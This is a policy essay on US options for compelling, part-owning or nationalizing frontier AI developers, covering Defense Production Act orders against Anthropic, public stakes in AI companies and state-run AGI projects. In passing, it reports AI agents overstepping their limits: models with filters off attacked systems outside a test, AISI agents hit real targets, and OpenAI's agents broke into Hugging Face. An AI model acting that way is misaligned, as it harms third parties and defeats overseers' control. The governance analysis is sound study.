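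An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency have also taken the view that companies can be forced to supply things they do not ordinarily make. But Baker argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly. Federal regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of vast powers based on ambiguous laws, which is partly why it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

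The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders. The government would have a better case under the Defense Production Act because it explicitly allows compulsion.

The act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military cannot meet its needs without disrupting the market. These conditions fit computing chips better than model weights, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

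#### Taking the weights

An order to hand over a model would raise the question that the Supreme Court faced in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled 6 to 3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. The Defense Production Act then allowed the president to requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedures, and Congress later let the requisition power lapse.

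The case does not prevent a president from using powers that Congress has granted, but it makes an outright seizure of weights under today's act hard to defend, because the act once included a power to take property and Congress let that power expire. Officials would have a better argument if they ordered the company to accept a contract to install a copy on government computers. The company would still own the model and be paid. Its engineers might still see little practical difference, because the government would have the weights either way.

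The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, and secret model weights would probably qualify. The government might still take them, but compensation could be expensive. A secure copy used only for defense might cost the company little more than a lost license fee. If the copy leaked, competitors could obtain the main asset of a company worth $380 billion in February.

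#### Training as speech

A company ordered to retrain its model could also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic choices about content are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The D.C. Circuit's rejection of Anthropic's speech claim does not settle the matter, because the Pentagon had stopped buying from the company, not ordered it to build a model it objected to.

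### One order from start to finish

Suppose Congress extends the act and the president orders a developer to supply its newest model for selecting military targets. The order contains five demands, and some have a much stronger legal basis than others.

| Demand | Legal position | What officials must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Strong, because this is an ordinary priority order | The model version and the amount of computing |
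| Drop the contract's limits on use | Disputed, but the allocation power may be enough | The permitted uses and who may approve them |
| Retrain the model to stop refusing targeting requests | Doubtful, because this may be a new product and raises speech claims | The requests it must answer and the safeguards it must keep |
| Install the weights on classified computers | Better as a compulsory contract than as a seizure | The files, supporting software and security measures |
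| Provide 20 engineers for six months | Disputed, because the act covers services but engineers can resign | Their skills, tasks and security clearances |

An order that asked only for "the weights" could leave the Pentagon with a file that it could not run properly. It would also need suitable chips, the software that runs the model and the tools that let the model work in steps. An order to remove "the safeguards" would be just as unclear, since a model may refuse a request because of its training, or a separate filter may block the request before it reaches the model. The Pentagon might want help with targeting but still want the model to refuse an employee who asks how to make a nerve agent. It would certainly want the model to stay within its authorized task. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, models with their cyber filters off attacked systems outside the exercise.

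After delivery, officials would have to check whether the company had complied. Suppose the order allowed the model to refuse no more than 1 percent of lawful targeting requests. If testers tried 30 requests and the model refused none, the true refusal rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They would need about 300 requests without a refusal to show that the rate was below 1 percent. The requests would also have to resemble real military work, so the testers would need help from people who do that work.

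A retrained model could pass that test by answering every request, yet judge targets less accurately than the original, either because the company was careless or because it did the minimum. To find out, testers would have to compare the two models on the same tasks. If accuracy had fallen, they would need enough machine-learning expertise to tell whether the company could reasonably have avoided the loss. Without that expertise, a court would have to rely largely on the company's explanation.

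The company's safest response would be to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days. Willfully disobeying a Title I order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the possibility of prison seriously.

A long court case could also make the order obsolete. The D.C. Circuit ruled nearly seven months after Hegseth's formal determination. At the AI Security Institute's February rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than double in that time. Officials could try to avoid this by demanding all future models as well, but the act's wording gives them the least support for ordering products that do not yet exist.

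### Who should set the limits on military use?

The department's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, within laws that Congress writes and courts interpret. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a model will perform a lawful task. A supplier that could withhold the model might influence military decisions without being answerable for the results.

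This argument is persuasive about who should direct the armed forces, but it does not show that the government should compel a particular company to help. If the Pentagon dislikes one supplier's terms, it can usually buy from another. Rozenshtein wrote in February that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Compulsion would be easier to justify if only one company had a model that the country urgently needed.

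"Any lawful use" also lets the department decide much of what is allowed. Congress has set few specific rules for military AI, and the Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, which Trump told it to review in June. Rozenshtein argues that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Setting them in law would answer the objection that a supplier was overruling elected leaders, and it might make Anthropic more willing to drop its own restrictions.

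Opponents of compulsion also argue that it would damage the cooperation the government depends on. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the 17 former officials expect the ruling to discourage companies from building safeguards and to limit the government's access to advanced AI. They cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. The Cato Institute, which favors limited government, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what officials were willing to do to force changes in their products.

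The evidence since February gives this warning only limited support. In April, Anthropic offered to help the government defend against the risks of Mythos Preview, and in September it signed the White House Accord, despite being on the Pentagon's blacklist. Other developers have continued to submit models for review. But none of them has had to retrain a model under a Defense Production Act order, so their cooperation shows little about what would happen after one.

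The risk of losing staff is probably greater, because retraining a model requires skilled people who can find other jobs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Google had entered that contract voluntarily, and engineers who objected to military work might be even less willing to do it under a government order. Replacing them could delay the model that the Pentagon wanted.

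Compulsion could also make companies less willing to volunteer information that officials do not know to ask for. The government learned of this autumn's discoveries in cryptography because AI companies disclosed them. The act can compel reports on known subjects, but it is a poor way to get early warning of something nobody in government expected. A company that feared an order to hand over its work might delay that warning.

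## Public shares in AI companies

A government that owns part of a company may be able to influence it without giving an order. In 2026 the Trump administration, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders all suggested that the American public should own shares in AI companies, but they had very different amounts of ownership and control in mind. By early December Congress had not passed any such plan, and no deal with OpenAI or Anthropic had become public.

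### From a private pitch to a Senate bill

OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In April 2026 the company published a version of the idea, a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and share the gains with every citizen, including people who own no stocks.

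In early June, the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving up shares, as Reuters columnist Mike Dolan recounts. Trump told reporters the next day that the arrangement could become almost “a partnership with the American public.”

The Financial Times reported the size of OpenAI's offer on July 2. According to Ziady (2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*), Altman and his colleagues had suggested that the leading American AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at the time. It would have been worth $62.5 billion in November, at the reported valuation of $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026).

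The other companies may not want to take part. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Trump was still undecided in the autumn. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, “I might. Maybe I could do that” (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that in the same interview he flatly rejected nationalizing the leading AI developers.

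The United States does not have a national sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by the state), though Trump called for one in February 2025. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues an executive order cannot create one.

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in new shares, on AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI receipts. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government. The bill covers data centers and robotics as well as AI models, so Nvidia and Tesla would also have to pay, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

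The $1,000 would be a yearly payment. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5 percent, or $350 billion, each year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The first payments would therefore depend heavily on companies such as Nvidia that already make large profits.

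Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January. In November, Democrats won control of the next Congress, so Sanders could reintroduce the bill to a friendlier majority, but Trump could still veto it.

### What a share gives its owner

Every share gives its owner a claim on income, through dividends and its sale price. Non-voting shares can pay as much as voting ones.

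Shareholders elect directors and vote on major changes such as mergers. They rarely vote on products, so even a large shareholder would normally influence a model's release through the board. Directors appoint the chief executive, question managers and see confidential plans.

Ordinary shareholders learn much less. They receive the company's published accounts and can sometimes inspect other records if they have a proper purpose. Large investors often negotiate for more access, but even they would need a separate agreement to test an unreleased model.

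A government can hold a veto over a company while owning almost none of it. In 2025 the U.S. government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the release of dangerous models and leave the profits to other shareholders. If the government wants to control releases, a golden share would work much better than 5 percent of the profits, but officials would still need to know when to use the veto.

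### A vote on delaying a release

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has ten directors. Government testers want it to delay a new model for three months while hospitals and utilities repair their software. The delay would reduce the company's value by 2 percent, or $20 billion.

| | 5 percent without votes | 50 percent with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the government's stake | $50 billion | $500 billion |
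| Government directors | None | Five of ten |
| What the government can do as an owner | Ask the company to wait | Vote for a delay, and win if one other director agrees |
| What the delay costs the government | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The second case has five government directors because Sanders's bill would give the government board seats in proportion to its stake. Half the seats would not quite give it control, because a five-to-five vote defeats a motion to delay the release as well as a motion to approve it. The government could therefore block the release if the company's rules required the board to approve new models, but not if managers could release a model unless the board stopped them.

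The bill would require directors representing the government to promote public safety, worker welfare and three other goals, even at the expense of profits. It would also make a sixth vote easier for them to get because, as American Action Forum notes, shareholders could not hold other directors liable for voting with them.

Greater control comes with a greater financial interest in a model's release. The public's interest in any one model would be small. A $10 billion loss would reduce the fund's yearly payout by $500 million, or about $1.50 per American. But if new safety rules slowed the whole industry and AI shares fell by 20 percent, each person's payment would fall by about $200, which both voters and the politicians who appointed the commissioners would notice.

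### The Intel precedent

The administration's favorite example is the government's deal with Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025, the government bought 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money from federal chip programs that had not originally required companies to give up shares. Before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised non-voting shares and no meddling, according to Fortune (2025). The government instead received common stock, which carries votes, but Intel said the government had agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government received no board seat or special right to information.

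The investment has done very well, though its value has swung widely. The stake was worth more than $50 billion in May 2026, when Trump said he "should have asked for more," Reuters reported. It peaked at $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The state can also lose money, as it did on General Motors. The government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker during the financial crisis in return for about 60 percent of the company, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares.

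It is harder to find a decision that Intel made because the government owned shares. The clearest use of influence came before the purchase, when Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Within days, Tan agreed to the stake. Some analysts expected companies seeking Trump's favor to buy more Intel chips, which would help Intel without giving the government any say over what Intel makes.

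Nvidia shows how much influence a government can have over a company without owning a share of it. In November its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. The White House had reportedly lobbied hard for his return, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Trump said only afterwards that it was “probably not too late” for a government stake. The administration's power over chipmakers seems to come mainly from export licenses, federal money and the president's public statements, all of which it can already use with AI companies.

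### Owning a company and judging its models

A board seat could improve the government's technical knowledge. A director can ask what a company plans to train next, how much computing power it has reserved and what its safety team has found. CAISI's agreements let its staff test the models that developers choose to submit, but a company's training plans matter as much as test results for judging how soon a dangerous capability will arrive.

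The director would need specialists to understand the answers. According to the summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one of the fund's seven commissioners would represent AI safety expertise. One expert could not follow the research of every company in the fund, so the government's directors would need technical staff of their own, who would be as hard to recruit as CAISI's. Directors must also protect company secrets, so they might not be free to tell government testers what they learned unless the law or the company allowed it.

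Ownership could also make the government less impartial when it evaluates AI companies. A CAISI tester who held OpenAI shares would probably have to sell them before evaluating its models, yet under these proposals the tester's employer would hold billions of dollars' worth. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, DeHaven compares the government to a referee with “a personal stake in the teams.”

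Political credit is probably a stronger temptation than money. Money alone may not distort many decisions, since a $62.5 billion stake is less than 1 percent of annual federal spending and the official reviewing a model would not receive any of it. But when Trump discussed the Intel gains with Fortune, he asked, “Do I get credit for it?” A president who had told voters they were partners in OpenAI would find it awkward to announce that the company's newest model was too dangerous to sell.

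If the government owned shares in only one developer, it could also profit by holding back a rival's model. Equal stakes in all the leading companies, as OpenAI suggested, would remove that incentive, but the government would then gain whenever the established companies kept out newcomers or free open-weight models. The American Action Forum warns that companies could use the government's place on their boards to press for rules that block competitors.

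Owning shares also creates a risk of insider trading. Through its reviews, the government learns before investors do that a model is unusually strong or that officials may restrict it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares, and a government that traded them could be accused of profiting from secret test results. Trump cited insider trading as a legal worry about owning part of Nvidia. Sanders's fund would avoid much of this problem because it could not sell its shares.

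Kalash, who supports limited public stakes, would put the shares in a fund separate from the agencies that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors would be independent and concerned only with its finances. This would protect the government's judgement fairly well, but a government short of experts would lose the technical information that makes a board seat attractive. Better testing agreements could provide much of that information without any shares. The separation would also be incomplete, because the president would still oversee the agencies that review models and could take credit for the fund's gains.

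### Shared gains, trust and investment

Sanders's main argument for public ownership is that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. He also wants the public to be able to refuse developments that would harm it. Altman also argues for sharing the gains but has not offered the public this power to refuse.

Ordinary taxes could also spread the gains, without giving the government shares. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes. But shares can gain value long before a company makes a profit to tax. The public would also bear losses if share prices fell. Sanders told AP that “we're not going to lose any money” if the AI bubble bursts (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). That is true only in the sense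 that the government would have paid nothing for the shares; households would still receive smaller payments.

Kalash argues from legitimacy. AI companies ask the public to trust them with systems that may change schools, courts and jobs, and he thinks a transparent public stake could help them earn that trust. He also acknowledges that a company might give up a few percent to avoid harsher regulation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) more bluntly describes Trump as demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. OpenAI's offer became public while the administration was limiting the release of GPT-5.6, but Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year by then, so the timing is weak evidence of such a trade.

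Adam Thierer fears politicized management. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, instead of leaving that to competition. This objection is strong against Sanders's bill, under which directors must vote for political goals and could oppose products that threaten jobs, but much weaker against a nonvoting 5 percent stake.

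Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, wrote in a post quoted by Buntz that “nobody is going to trust an American AI company” partly owned by the US government. He compared the distrust he expects from foreigners to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. Foreign customers already had reason to worry, because in June the government cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models without owning any of the company. A passive stake would not give the government more access to customers' data, but foreign customers might reasonably doubt that the stake would stay passive.

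Dolan reports that critics of state ownership see it as a risk to private investment, among other dangers, although he notes that Intel's shares had roughly quintupled in value since the government bought in. Intel is a poor guide to the AI proposals because it received $8.9 billion for its shares, while AI companies would receive nothing. Investors might still tolerate a 5 percent gift of shares. Sanders's tax would be much harder on them because it would also apply to shares issued later, so the government's stake would stay at 50 percent. For every $10 billion that investors put into a company, $5 billion of the added value would belong to the fund, so the investment would have to double in value before private shareholders as a group broke even. Companies could borrow instead, but that is risky for a business that has yet to make a profit.

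## Proposals for a single state-run AI project

In a state-run project, government officials would direct a single frontier AI program and decide what it built. They could delay a release on their own authority, whereas a government with half the seats on a company's board would need one more vote. Supporters disagree about the project's purpose. Some want the United States to build much more powerful AI before China does, while others want to take the technology away from its present owners.

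### From a forecast to a demand

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with his long essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work as well as a person, and the far more capable "superintelligence" he expected to follow. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their work, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without literal nationalization if the companies worked for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or formed a joint venture with the government.

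Axios warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's “Situational Awareness”* (2024) that the essay relied heavily on speculation. Aschenbrenner had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in the subject. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds it odd that a self-described believer in the private sector would call for “the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.” Aschenbrenner answers that he was mainly making a prediction, and that working at an AI company had changed his mind about what startups could handle.

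In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, called for a “Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring” AGI. But the measures it specified would have left the ownership of AI companies unchanged. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority. Others in government adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race “Manhattan Project 2,” according to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

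The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revived discussion of a state-run AI project in early 2026. According to Futurism, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it “might be better if building AGI were a government project,” though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* adds that he considered a close partnership between governments and companies “super important.” Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they eliminated office jobs while refusing to help the military.

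Later in the year, writers on the left began to call for public ownership. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued in July that if taxpayers had to rescue the industry, they should own it. In August, Schneier and Sanders made a similar proposal for OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes that the government seize AI companies without waiting for a crash or compensating their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its control a question of sovereignty. He objects to a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He reads those thresholds as permission for anything smaller, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make lesser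 harm lawful. He would use the Defense Production Act to carry out the seizure, but the Act no longer includes a power to take property.

These proposals might all produce a state-run project, but officials would run it very differently under each one. The commission wanted a race to AGI, while a government that shared Ackerman's fears might use the same project to slow AI down.

### Testing the security argument

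The security case for a takeover is that advanced AI will be decisive in war and rivals will copy it because companies cannot protect it from foreign spies, so the state must take over.

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a military conflict. In 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview against Chinese networks within two months of the model's announcement, and AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that alarmed the agency. These events support the weaker claim that no government could ignore such tools. But the British tests of network attacks used simulated targets, and nothing published so far shows that having the best model would win a war.

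Aschenbrenner also expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push the US government toward a state-run project in about 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach was serious, but it was not an attack on critical infrastructure. The administration responded with a voluntary accord, and Trump rejected nationalization.

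*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. Outsiders cannot check such a broad claim because the companies and intelligence agencies keep most of what they know secret. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a more cautious finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. The government can provide that assistance without taking over AI development, and the president's June memorandum already directs the NSA to offer it.

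Government control would not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that a national project would be hard to secure.

Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. OpenAI reached roughly the same level of cyber ability as Anthropic within weeks in April 2026, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on earlier tasks. If Chinese companies are advancing mainly through their own research, tighter security will gain the United States little time. If they depend on the outputs of American models to train their own, a project that served no public customers would deny them those outputs, but it would also lose the revenue and user feedback that help pay for and improve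 the next model.

Even if rivals could catch up only by stealing, the state would not necessarily need to run the work. It can guard a data center, vet employees and block a release without choosing the next experiment. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow during a sudden leap in capabilities. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. Competing companies would be unlikely to wait for one another in such a crisis, so he is right that somebody would need the authority to decide for all of them. But an emergency law could give officials that authority over private companies, and he admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent to make such decisions.

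### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, offered a different forecast soon after Aschenbrenner's essay. They argued that owning AI companies is different from controlling them, and that the US government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security. They therefore expected it to add powers one at a time as its concerns grew, a process they called soft nationalization, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They were not recommending this approach.

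They gave practical reasons for doubting a full takeover. American policy has long favored private competition, and Google's AI work is closely tied to the rest of its business. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was already worth about $3 trillion. They listed thirteen sets of measures that a government could combine, several of which had close parallels by December 2026.

| Kind of control | Closest US example by December 2026 |
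|---|---|
| Oversight | Voluntary review of new models before release |
| Limits on customers | Approval of about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on development | The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research |
| Security requirements | NSA help with protecting models, for companies that want it |
| Shares | Talk of a 5 percent stake, with no deal announced |
| Daily management | No public example |

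So far this has been a better forecast than Aschenbrenner's, although his deadline has not yet passed. Its weakness is the assumption that officials will stay only moderately worried. A government that truly feared superintelligence might overcome the legal and financial obstacles quickly, as governments did when they intervened across much of the economy in early 2020. Cheng and Katzke answer that such concern would probably take two to five years to build. Officials would try lesser measures in the meantime, and the results would influence whether they went further.

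Another drawback of soft nationalization is that it can proceed without Congress debating who is in charge, which is easy to miss because the change is gradual. A law creating a state-run project would at least force that debate. The measures of 2026 came mostly from executive orders, export controls and private requests, and the government has kept some of the rules secret.

### Open global investment

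The philosopher Nick Bostrom would limit the government's power as well as the companies'. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including rivals of the United States. He suggests that a single country might own up to 20 percent. Shares of different classes could carry from one to 1,000 votes each, to give more say to founders or countries that accepted common safety rules.

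The host government could still block a product, order better security or stop the development of more advanced models. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Bostrom calls this a kind of "dual veto," because the company and the government could each refuse a dangerous plan.

He also argues that this would be fairer than an American project, which would leave out 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world shares something equally and everybody else has none of it, then

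G = 1 − p

Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the Gini coefficient for an American project would be about 0.96 even if every citizen benefited equally. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. Both outcomes are very unequal, the difference between them is small, and the stock figure is a rough guess. But the comparison at least undermines the assumption that public ownership by one country is more representative than private ownership.

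The events of 2026 cast doubt on both parts of the bargain. Anthropic was able to veto the Pentagon's terms, but it lost its place in the military supply chain. In June the government barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, which would worry any foreign shareholder who had relied on a promise of fair treatment. Bostrom suggests stronger guarantees, such as placing data centers in several countries or giving foreign governments digital keys that could shut down American data centers if enough of those governments agreed. US officials would probably see the keys as a security threat.

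Bostrom concedes that rivals might buy shares and build their own AGI anyway. He also accepts that regulation could fall behind if AI advances suddenly, and that the government might then need its own representatives inside the company. That would bring his model close to soft nationalization.

### What a state-run project would have to contain

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the United States could make a centralized AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it should start one. She warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving the work to companies would. In her view, the project's leaders should keep assessing whether anyone can control such systems, stay willing to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She also proposes seven safety features, based on interviews with experts.

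- Technical staff would have fast ways to report danger to the leadership, and protection if they dissented.
- Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and work would resume at each checkpoint only after a positive case for safety.
- A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject new training runs.
- Internal auditors would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
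- A geopolitics division would follow foreign progress and prepare for events such as stolen weights or an attempted seizure of power from inside.
- Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- The project would set limits on how much of its research AI systems could do.

Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and after each set increase in "effective compute," which is computing power adjusted for better methods. For example, OpenAI's policy set that increase at a doubling, Anthropic's at fourfold and Google DeepMind's at sixfold. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would produce six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

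For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A similar channel would help only if someone recognized the danger, and OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

The board would matter most, because it could overrule managers who wanted to keep racing. Its members would need strong protection from dismissal, because the White House removed the head of CAISI within days of his arrival in April 2026, and a board that could stop a national project would face much greater pressure.

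### What centralization could gain and lose

A single project at a few guarded sites is easier to protect from theft than several companies with thousands of employees and customers. However, a spy who got inside would find everyone's best methods in one place. The project could reduce that risk by giving each team only the information it needed, as the Manhattan Project did, but researchers would then find it harder to learn from one another.

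Merging American AI developers into one project would let them pause without losing ground to each other. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. A single project could keep some internal competition. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium and two bomb designs, and Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team.

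A race between countries would be harder to stop. Bostrom thinks rivals would have more reason to build their own AGI if they could not share in an American project. Aschenbrenner replies that they will race anyway, and that the United States needs a clear lead to have time for safety work and to enforce limits on others. Both could be right, since a project might give the United States a larger lead while also convincing China to spend more. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the historian Adam Tooze draws a warning from the nuclear arms race, citing an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996. Much of the money went to contractors, who had a strong incentive to keep the government alarmed.

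**Concentration of power.** Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained American leaders for more than two centuries. His model for public control is nuclear weapons, but Gibbons points out that the president alone can order their use, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Secrecy would weaken the usual checks further. Bostrom writes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death. A board established by Congress would reduce this danger. Without one, a state project would probably concentrate power more than the present companies do, because they could no longer compete with and expose one another.

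A national project could buy chips and electricity on a scale few companies could match, but it might start late. Aschenbrenner recounts that after Albert Einstein's 1939 letter about a possible atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research. The full effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter. During a two-year delay, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. Supporters can reply that the bomb project moved quickly once it began, testing a weapon in July 1945.

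A state-run project could delay a model for safety reasons without losing sales, because it would have no customers. Whether it did so would depend on its orders, and a project created to beat China would have reason to hurry. Secrecy would also make its work harder for outside researchers to examine. AISI's accident in July, when agents in its test attacked real targets, shows that government specialists can misjudge a powerful model. AISI published an account of its mistakes, but a secret project might not disclose its own unless the law required it to report them to Congress.

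### China's companies and America's public models

Advocates of an American project often assume that China has one or will soon start one. Bostrom wrote in mid-2025 that no national government was publicly known to operate a frontier AGI effort. The leading Chinese models in the British and American tests came from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The Chinese state influences such companies through money and rules. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that the state heavily subsidizes favored industries, including AI and advanced chips, and that resources are increasingly concentrated in state-owned companies. By June 2024 those companies made up 54 percent of the market value of the 100 largest firms on Chinese exchanges. Since 2023 developers have had to submit many public AI services for a security assessment. State-backed investors also hold 1 percent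 "golden shares" in units of ByteDance and Alibaba.

This looks more like soft nationalization than a Manhattan Project. But the difference may matter less in China, because a company there has little chance of defeating a government order in court the way Anthropic did in California. A secret Chinese project is also possible. Its chips and electricity would be hard to hide completely, so American intelligence agencies should look for evidence of one before the US government starts a project in response.

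The United States already has a program described in some of the same language. Tooze reports that the White House has compared its Genesis initiative to the Manhattan Project. Under the November 2025 order that launched it, the Department of Energy is to train scientific models on federal data and build AI agents that help with research. Such models could become very good at physics or chemistry, but the order did not create a government rival to the general models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

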